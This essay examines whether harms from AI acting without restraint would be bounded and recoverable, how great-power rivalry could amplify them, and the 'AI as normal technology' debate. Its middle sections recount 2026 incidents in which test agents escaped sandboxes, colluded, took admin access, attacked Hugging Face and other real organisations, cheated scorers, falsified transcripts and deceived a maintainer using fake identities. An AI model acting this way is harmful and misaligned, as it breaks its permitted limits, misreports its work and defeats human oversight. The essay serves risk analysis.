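# Whether the harms of unleashed AI would be bounded and recoverable, and how geopolitical instability could amplify them

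## What does it mean for AI's harms to be bounded and recoverable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write and run code, operate other software and work through long tasks with little supervision, and companies and governments are connecting them to services that many people rely on. Researchers disagree about what would happen if such systems acted without effective restraint. Some expect serious damage that societies could limit and then repair, while others expect at least part of the damage to be permanent, up to and including human extinction. In either case, rivalry between great powers could make an accident more likely, turn it into a war, or keep states from cooperating afterwards.

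Part of the disagreement comes from people using "catastrophe", "loss of control" and "recovery" in several senses. A claim that sounds reckless in one sense can be nearly trivial in another.

### How AI comes to act without restraint

*Unleashed AI* means AI acting without effective restraint, which can happen in three ways. A system may escape control, for example by disabling its monitoring software or copying itself to computers its operators cannot reach. A developer may release a system without safeguards. Or a user may deliberately set one loose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes overlapping cases, including AI systems that actively undermine control, people who passively cede it, and people who choose to release highly agentic AI, which pursues goals through many steps on its own.

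The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists malice and a sincere belief that humans should have less control over AI among the possible motives for doing the last of these on purpose. Some users may also grow so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from its restrictions. It is very uncertain how common such people are and whether they could steer future systems.

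Misalignment and misuse call for different protections. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of how AI could cause irreversible disaster, distinguishes misalignment, in which a system's behaviour diverges from what its designers intended, from misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may help with misalignment, but it does nothing about users whose instructions are harmful. In practice, the two also overlap. For example, a person might release a system out of conviction and then find that it no longer responds to anyone.

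How much damage an unleashed system can do depends heavily on where it is deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several factors, including the criticality of the systems the AI interacts with (a power grid or a shop's website), its access to resources such as the internet and cloud computing, and its permissions, for instance to run code or move money. An agent that can rent its own servers has many more opportunities to copy itself elsewhere than a customer-service chatbot does.

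### Size and permanence

A harm is *bounded* if physical, technical or social limits stop it from growing beyond a stated size. Malicious software spreads only to machines that have the flaw it exploits. An epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and a government can end a bank run by closing the banks. So the claim that AI's harms are bounded is incomplete until somebody names both the size and what would keep the harm below it. The size matters because a bound can still allow enormous harm, as "It will not kill everyone" does.

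Limits can also fail together. In a *correlated failure*, many systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or weakness. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that five layers of safeguards may protect no better than one if they all rely on the same communications network.

A harm is *recoverable* if people can later restore their population, institutions and control over their future. Recovery does not bring back the dead, so a recoverable harm can still be terrible.

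The size of a harm does not determine whether it is permanent. If an AI agent deletes a firm's customer database and the firm restores it from the previous night's backup, the harm is small and repairable. The Covid-19 pandemic was huge but, for humanity as a whole, also repairable. In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes it as the biggest global disaster since the Second World War, with a death toll that may exceed 25 million, but holds that it did not threaten humanity's entire future. Now suppose that governments, courts, banks and armies hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until nobody has the knowledge or the power to take the decisions back. No single day would have looked like a disaster, nobody need have died, and people might be richer than ever. But if no realistic way back remains, the loss is permanent.

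Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, drew a related distinction at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They took twelve scenarios from the literature and scored each for severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and for persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They then proposed three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
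- *Bounded loss of control* does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

This scheme is useful for emergency planners, but it does not fully capture recoverability. Persistence concerns whether people can stop a harm, and a process stopped within a day can still leave irreparable damage. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, so the scheme omits permanent losses that happen quietly.

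### Existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk, philosophers' term for the risk of the worst permanent outcomes, in 2002. Sienicki and Sienicki summarise his definition as covering the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, and also any lasting and severe loss of what such life could have become. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines it more briefly as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in the online forum post *what is existential security*. An *existential catastrophe* is the event itself, which in Ord's account can be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia.

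Sienicki and Sienicki use nearly the same trio, but their third category is *permanent human disempowerment*, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of regaining it. This difference affects how some borderline cases are classified. If a handful of people ruled the world forever with the help of obedient AI, that would be an inescapable dystopia, but whether humanity had lost its influence would depend on whose influence counts. Sienicki and Sienicki leave that for each assessment to specify.

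Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers the concept not completely clear and surveys rival definitions. One choice is whether to define the catastrophe ex post, by what is actually lost, or ex ante, by how far humanity's prospects have fallen. Suppose a ruined civilisation has one chance in ten of ever rebuilding. Under an ex ante definition based on a large fall in the expected value of the future, the existential catastrophe has already happened, whereas under an ex post definition the answer depends on whether the survivors rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki favour the ex post reading because they hold that a low estimated chance of recovery is not itself an irreversible collapse.

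### Why survival is not recovery

A catastrophe that leaves survivors is not extinction, but it can still be existential. The survivors may be too few or too scattered to sustain a population, numerous but permanently unable to rebuild what a civilisation needs, or prosperous but without any say in where their civilisation is going. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore count a catastrophe as non-existential only if humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment.

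What physically survives may also matter less than whether people can use it. A society can keep its engineers, machines and libraries but lose the communications, trusted information and recognised authority it needs to send an engineer to the right machine. *Resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand a shock, keep essential services running and recover, depends on such coordination as much as on stockpiles.

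Recovery does not have to bring back the old states, companies or technologies. West Germany and Japan recovered after 1945 under new constitutions, without their previous regimes. Sienicki and Sienicki judge recovery by whether people preserve or regain enough capacity for a viable human future. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for responding to AI emergencies, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers not only the speed of repair but also whether a recovery keeps humanity's options open and preserves continuity of governance. Continuity of governance is a slightly stricter test than Sienicki and Sienicki's if it means that existing governments survive. If it means only that some ability to govern survives, the two tests largely agree.

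It is also hard to show that a loss would be permanent. A society that has not recovered after a hundred years might still recover after two hundred. Anyone who claims that a loss is irreversible, usually a pessimist, therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery. Optimists who expect humanity to recover also have to explain which people, knowledge and institutions would remain to rebuild.

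### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses *loss of control* only for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the extremely costly cases, people can still recover control. Gruetzemacher bases his framework on this distinction. In the most severe response he describes, authorities shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse. That response might itself be a global catastrophe. He adds that cases where regaining control is impossible would not necessarily end in extinction, but could leave people marginalised or stuck in a dystopia indefinitely.

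Other definitions of loss of control differ on whether it must be irreversible. Stix and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat it as irreversible, whereas the Singapore Consensus requires that there be no clear way to regain control. The claim that loss of control would be very hard to reverse is therefore nearly true by definition under the Singapore Consensus, but an open empirical question under the EU code.

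*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if AI disrupts a society badly enough, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, leaving nobody in charge.

### Putting the pieces into one formula

Sienicki and Sienicki connect catastrophe, recovery and the undramatic route in a short piece of probability accounting. In simpler notation:

**existential risk = p(1 − Q) + s**

*p* is the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The assessor chooses the threshold for such a catastrophe. A common-sense choice is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, within five years. *Q* is the probability that such a catastrophe, if it happens, does not lead to an existential one. *s* is the probability of an existential catastrophe without a global catastrophe first. The main case is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence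 as institutions come to depend on AI instead of people.

The formula follows from the rule for multiplying probabilities, and it holds whatever the causes are. The paper calls it an accounting identity and offers no estimates. It shows which quantity an argument is about. Evidence that AI could kill a great many people raises *p* but doesn't settle *Q*. Evidence that societies rebuild well after disasters supports a high *Q* and has almost no bearing on *s*.

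A collapse that kills one person in twenty and never reverses would fall under *s*, because the death toll is below the threshold of one in ten. So would a swift seizure of power by AI with few deaths.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, let *p* be 10%, *Q* 95% and *s* 1% in a calm world. The catastrophe term is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, and total existential risk is 1.5%. Two thirds of that risk comes from *s*, even though a global catastrophe is ten times as likely as the events that *s* covers.

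*Q* depends on how much the irrecoverable outcomes overlap, since they can share causes. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, a 95% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse, and a 95% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. The chance of avoiding all three could lie anywhere from 85%, if they never coincide, to 95%, if they always do. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 86%, but that assumes the outcomes are independent.

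*Q* can fall even when total risk falls. Suppose a new safeguard halves *p* in the calm world from 10% to 5%, mostly by preventing disasters from which people would have recovered anyway, and cuts the catastrophe term only from 0.5% to 0.4%. *Q* drops from 95% to 92% because the remaining disasters are worse on average, but total risk also drops, to 1.4%.

### Rivalry as a risk factor

Geopolitical instability can be treated as what Ord calls a *risk factor*, a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely or worse without being one itself. He borrowed the idea from global health, where researchers sort illness by disease but also estimate how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to several diseases. Ord's leading example is war between great powers. He guessed that removing the prospect of such a war this century might remove as much as a tenth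 of all existential risk, which he put at about one in six, a reduction of more than one percentage point. These estimates are one philosopher's judgements, and they cover existential risk from all causes, not just AI.

Rivalry short of war could act on AI risk at three moments.

*Before an incident*, geopolitical instability could raise *p* by making people less careful. Ord describes a race in which developers cut corners on safety to reach advanced AI first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise expects strategic pressure to shape where and how quickly people deploy AI, and warns that deployers may spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

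*During an incident*, rivalry could lead to *escalation*, in which successive responses make a conflict more violent or widen its scope. A government whose power grid fails may not know whether a rival attacked it or an AI system ran out of control. *Attribution*, establishing who or what caused an incident and whether anyone intended it, takes time, and a frightened government may not think it has enough. Escalation can turn a limited incident into a global catastrophe, which again raises *p*, and it can destroy the means of recovery, which lowers *Q*.

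*Afterwards*, rivalry could obstruct repair. An AI system may have spread to computers in many countries, and Gruetzemacher notes that countries would then have to coordinate or violate each other's sovereignty to deal with it. Ord had expected humanity to unite against a clear common danger, but concluded from the Covid pandemic that such unity lasts a few months before polarisation sets in.

Suppose severe rivalry doubles *p* to 20% and lowers *Q* to 80%, while *s* stays at 1%. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

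| World | p | Q | p(1 − Q) | s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 95% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Less care, recovery unaffected | 20% | 95% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Same care, recovery obstructed | 10% | 80% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Severe rivalry | 20% | 80% | 4% | 1% | 5% |

The catastrophe term grows eightfold, from 0.5% to 4%, because catastrophes become twice as likely and each is four times as likely to lead to an existential one (1 − *Q* rises from 5% to 20%). Separately, these effects would add 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points to the total, but because they multiply, together they add 3.5. A study of rivalry that covered only carelessness in AI development, or only cooperation after a disaster, would therefore miss a good part of the danger even if its estimates were correct.

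Holding *s* fixed is a simplification that probably understates the total. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to hand decisions to AI sooner and take them back later. If that raised *s* from 1% to 2%, the total under severe rivalry would be 6%.

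## What damage have AI systems done when they acted outside their limits?

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into the computers of real organisations. Most of the known cases began as tests of hacking ability. In these tests, developers and government institutes switch off a model's usual safeguards to see what it can do. The testers gave the agents practice targets, but the agents went on to attack real ones. The known damage was small. People who expect AI's harms to stay bounded can cite these cases, but whether the cases support them depends largely on why the damage stayed small.

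### The attack on Hugging Face

The biggest incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal server. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used this server to leave each other messages, then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

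METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' reasons. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually stuck on one of these. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

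By then the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and disqualify them. They looked for clues to how the scorer worked, and hundreds of them broke into a company to get around this check. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because it would help the other agents.

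Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's live systems. They also collected credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. OpenAI says they went from a first foothold to high-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. The harm to customers seems to have been limited. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, according to which the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking exercises.

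Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, through monitoring software that uses AI to sort real warnings from noise. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To analyse more than 17,000 logged events, they first tried commercial AI models, which refused to process the attack data, so they ran a freely downloadable model on their own hardware. The company did not say how much it lost or how long the rebuilding took. The recovery was not quite complete, because replacing a stolen password makes it useless but copying a private file cannot be undone.

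When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, neither it nor OpenAI knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had told the police about the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring picked up odd activity on its internal systems, and on 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

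OpenAI then blocked the evaluation and began rebuilding its own compromised cluster. By 23 July it believed it had shut down everything running on that family of models, but it found one more copy on 29 July. The alert on 19 July had been set off by other agents making themselves administrators of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, which was unrelated to Hugging Face. In one case, they used key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage.

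### Break-ins that nobody noticed

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

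In four of the runs, the made-up target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company, which it had not set out to attack.

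In the remaining case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees that decision to stop as a hopeful sign because the model was the most recent of the three, but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases.

Anthropic informed the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. It was helping the two repair the damage but did not publish a cost or a repair time.

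Anthropic's first search missed a fourth case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's system during a test, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

All four cases occurred in environments supplied by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta and Google have also had cases in tests run by Irregular. When several developers rely on one supplier, a single misunderstanding can affect them all, a small example of correlated failure.

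### Deceiving people in the open

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of its sandbox. But in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

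In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer still refused. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used.

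AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within about an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It also admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

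### How long it took

The table also includes an OpenAI agent's access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Start | End of the delay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | Agents began acting against outsiders, 25 July | AISI's monitoring raised an alert, 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | Agents attacked, 11 July | OpenAI identified its agents, 20 July | 9 days |
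| Medicare portal | An agent gained access, 18 June | The Australian government received a report, 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three cases | April | Anthropic found it, late July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | Anthropic found it, August | At least 6 months |

These gaps measure different things. The Medicare figure runs until the government heard about the access, so OpenAI may have known earlier. In the Hugging Face case, the nine days are how long OpenAI took to recognise its own agents. Hugging Face had detected the attack and responded before 16 July.

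The nine-day figure also makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the company had seen related behaviour before. In late May, an internal team observed agents using the improvised message board and getting onto the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet.

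Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. OpenAI's tools had mostly worked, but it took weeks for anyone with authority to understand what the alerts meant.

A delay matters more when the attacker is fast. The nine-day delay was more than sixteen times as long as the agents needed to get from one foothold to control of several clusters. The damage at Hugging Face stopped growing because Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own. The organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed the intruder, so they could not cut it off.

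### Why the damage stayed small

The optimists' case is stronger because these tests were run under harsh conditions. The testers had switched off safeguards and told capable models to hack, and at OpenAI hundreds of agents cooperated for days. Even so, no deaths were reported, and fairly ordinary precautions did much to limit the damage. Hugging Face watched its logs and replaced its passwords, PyPI screened new packages, and a maintainer read the code before accepting it. OpenAI and Anthropic both maintain that the safeguards on their released products would have caught the behaviour. If they are right, an agent in everyday use is less dangerous than these were.

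However, some limits on the damage, such as the agents' goal, did not depend on anyone's defences. The agents were trying to pass a test, and wrecking Hugging Face would not have helped. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's investigation, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An agent working for someone who did want to break things could have used the same access very differently.

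Time also limited the Hugging Face attack. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running around the start of 12 July, and activity against the company fell sharply. METR does not know why the agents stopped.

The testers also controlled the machines that the models ran on, so OpenAI and AISI could end the runs once they understood what was happening. OpenAI later stopped training the research model altogether. Nobody would have that control over a system that had copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, or over a model that anyone could download and run. The incidents of 2026 are therefore much weaker evidence about AI that nobody can switch off than about agents that temporarily exceed their limits while their operators can still stop them.

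Losses may also be the wrong measure of these incidents. In several of them, agents tried to plant code where other people's computers would fetch or run it automatically. Mythos 5 succeeded for an hour and reached 15 machines. An agent in the AISI tests failed because a maintainer refused. At OpenAI, an agent replaced a trusted software image on the internal package server with its own, and the company found no sign that any other system had run it. The damage from such an attack depends on how many computers pick up the code before someone removes it. An hour in a popular package could do far more damage than an hour in an obscure one, even though the two attacks might look the same to the attacker.

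### Who wrote the record

Most of this information comes from the organisations whose agents misbehaved. METR's investigation is the main independent check on OpenAI, and its access included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment. But OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting choices.

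The bigger problem is that the agreement left out three questions, which METR did not examine: how far the security breach extended, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last two especially need answers before anyone can infer from this attack that future ones will be mild.

Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents changed within weeks. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it still blamed operational security but added two alignment problems, one of which was motivated reasoning. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that the company had refused to give them information they had requested. Anthropic announced in September that METR had since agreed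 to investigate these incidents too, for an initial eight weeks.

The record also excludes incidents that nobody has found. Anthropic discovered its first three only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look, and its first search missed the fourth. Developers search for such incidents by reading transcripts, which agents can tamper with. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples it saw were small trials aimed at fooling the automatic scorer, but METR cannot rule out that it missed more elaborate ones. The incidents most likely to be missing from the record are those in which an agent concealed its actions well.

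### What a run of small incidents can rule out

Suppose there had been ten incidents, all small, independent and alike. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of disaster per incident could still be as high as about 26%, because with that chance a run of ten without a disaster would happen about one time in twenty. It would take around 100 such incidents to bring the limit down to 3%. Few people would guess anything near 26%, but that is because of what they know about computers and companies, since ten incidents alone cannot rule it out.

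The size of the worst case is even harder to judge. In two hypothetical worlds, half of all incidents cost less than $2 million. In the first, the chance that a loss exceeds a given size halves with every additional $2 million. In the second, it halves each time the size doubles. The table uses these invented figures to give the median worst loss in each world.

| World | Worst of 10 incidents | Worst of 1,000 incidents |
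|---|---|---|
| Chance halves with every further $2 million | $8 million | $21 million |
| Chance halves with every doubling | $15 million | $1.4 billion |

After ten incidents, a worst loss of about $10 million would be unremarkable in either world, so an observer could not tell them apart. After a thousand, the worst loss in the second world would typically be nearly seventy times as large as in the first. The distribution of losses in the second world has a *heavy tail*, meaning rare events account for much of the total damage.

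AI intrusions may belong in the second world, because each compromised machine may hold credentials that let the attack spread to others. That happened at Hugging Face, and again when the package that Mythos 5 published gave access to a security company's systems. But spreading attacks also stop when they run out of vulnerable machines or when a defender disconnects the compromised ones, and the few incidents so far don't show how soon that would usually happen.

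Even the frequency of incidents is uncertain. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. These rates describe different situations, because AISI had deliberately left the internet open and, in some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Neither rate is a good guide to how often an agent in a bank or a hospital would overstep its limits.

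The calculation also assumed that the incidents were alike, but AI incidents are not, because the models keep changing. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is one person's view, but AISI's experience shows that a good record can quickly go out of date. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it now says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.

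## Why do some researchers expect society to absorb the damage, and are they right?

A short run of mild incidents cannot show that later ones will be mild too, so anyone who expects that needs a reason why AI's damage would stop growing. The best-known reason comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect people to adopt it gradually and stay in control of it, as people did with electricity and the internet. The word does not imply that AI is harmless or unimportant.

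These researchers argue that AI's abilities spread slowly, that a capable system does not automatically become a powerful one, and that people have many ways of controlling it. They add that defenders can also use AI, so governments should strengthen society's defences instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands. The claim about slow spread has held up fairly well in the ordinary economy, but slow spread offers little protection against an attacker or an escaped agent. The events of 2026 counted most against the claims about power and control.

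The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group expects *recursive self-improvement* to begin within two to ten years. In this process, AI systems would do AI research well enough to produce better systems, which would then do the research better. The group thinks that if this happens, arguments about what AI cannot do will soon be out of date.

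### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to use them. Methods can improve quickly, but most benefits and risks arise when people use the products, and adoption takes time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

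Adoption is even slower where mistakes can cause serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in internal tests, but in use it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. A hospital that used it has good reason to test the next system slowly.

The AI Futures Project objects that these examples come from the most cautious users, whereas the boldest users set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a hospital needing to approve a purchase. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that surveys like this often count dull tasks such as transcribing notes. In one survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on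 a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

The two sides also care about different adopters. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI companies, governments and armed forces, and it seems to be right about how quickly AI companies adopt AI. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents. But that has little bearing on how quickly a hospital or a water company will adopt them.

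Slow adoption does limit one kind of harm, since an AI system cannot crash a power grid by mistake if nobody has connected it to one. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. The attacker only needs the victim to have a computer with a flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan defend their economic and safety forecasts with largely separate arguments, and consider it coherent to accept one forecast without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but still thinks it is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action.

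### Bottlenecks

A related argument is that the physical world and human institutions limit even a brilliant AI system. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because developers could expand road trials only as far as safety allowed. New medicines and economic policies also need trials on real people. Much of what organisations know is not written down, and some institutions barely change. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes are well known.

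The AI Futures Project replies that self-driving cars took decades to develop because today's AI needs far more examples than a teenager, who learns to drive in a few months. It adds that future AI may not need so many. The group expects continuous but very steep growth rather than a sudden jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. But they add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. That is a large concession, because leading companies are working towards it. Fortune reports that OpenAI has acknowledged it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" there.

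Recent evidence on autonomy somewhat weakens their case. In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code, and that it had released neither the code nor the logs. They still accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work almost unaided for very long periods on certain tasks. But Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote a paper, announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), that proposes measuring reliability separately because it lags behind accuracy.

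Bottlenecks slow down useful work more than they slow down attacks. A drug trial takes years largely because researchers must avoid hurting people, which an attacker doesn't need to do. Unreliability is also less of a problem for an attacker, who can fail many times and still do harm with one success. But some attacks do face physical limits. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill that no chatbot can supply. The bottleneck argument therefore supports a bound on harms that require making something physical, but it is much weaker for harms done entirely through software.

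### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that its power, meaning its capacity to change its environment, has to increase with them. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, where the human partner adds almost nothing. In particular, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

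The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should be near human level. Each generation's best forecasters might have looked unbeatable until somebody found a better method. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this supports their view, because people improve by using better tools. Their reply is fair for now, but it assumes that the person using the tools will always have something to contribute.

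How an AI system would gain power matters more to whether the harm would be bounded. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system power in stages, after it has proved itself on less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, it would soon be taken out of service and fixed.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found flaws and took administrator access that nobody had given them. In computer systems, skill at hacking leads very directly to access, and access is power in the sense that Narayanan and Kapoor define. Keeping that access was harder, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days. The incident weakens the claim that people decide how much power AI gets, but it doesn't show whether an AI system could keep power when people are trying to take it back.

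### Controls that exist and controls that people use

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most discussions of control consider only training a model to behave well or having a person approve its every action. Engineers have many other options. They can audit a system before release, monitor it while it runs, install circuit breakers that stop it at a set threshold, and make its actions reversible. They can also follow the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that controlling AI without first aligning it does not seem particularly hard.

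The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. It compares them to ordinary password rules, which work well against common criminals but badly against a national intelligence agency. Organisations facing hostile spies must also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent problem for AI is alignment.

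In 2026, the controls failed long before any such opponent appeared. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, argues in *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI escape responsibility. If she is right, Narayanan and Kapoor were correct that good controls exist.

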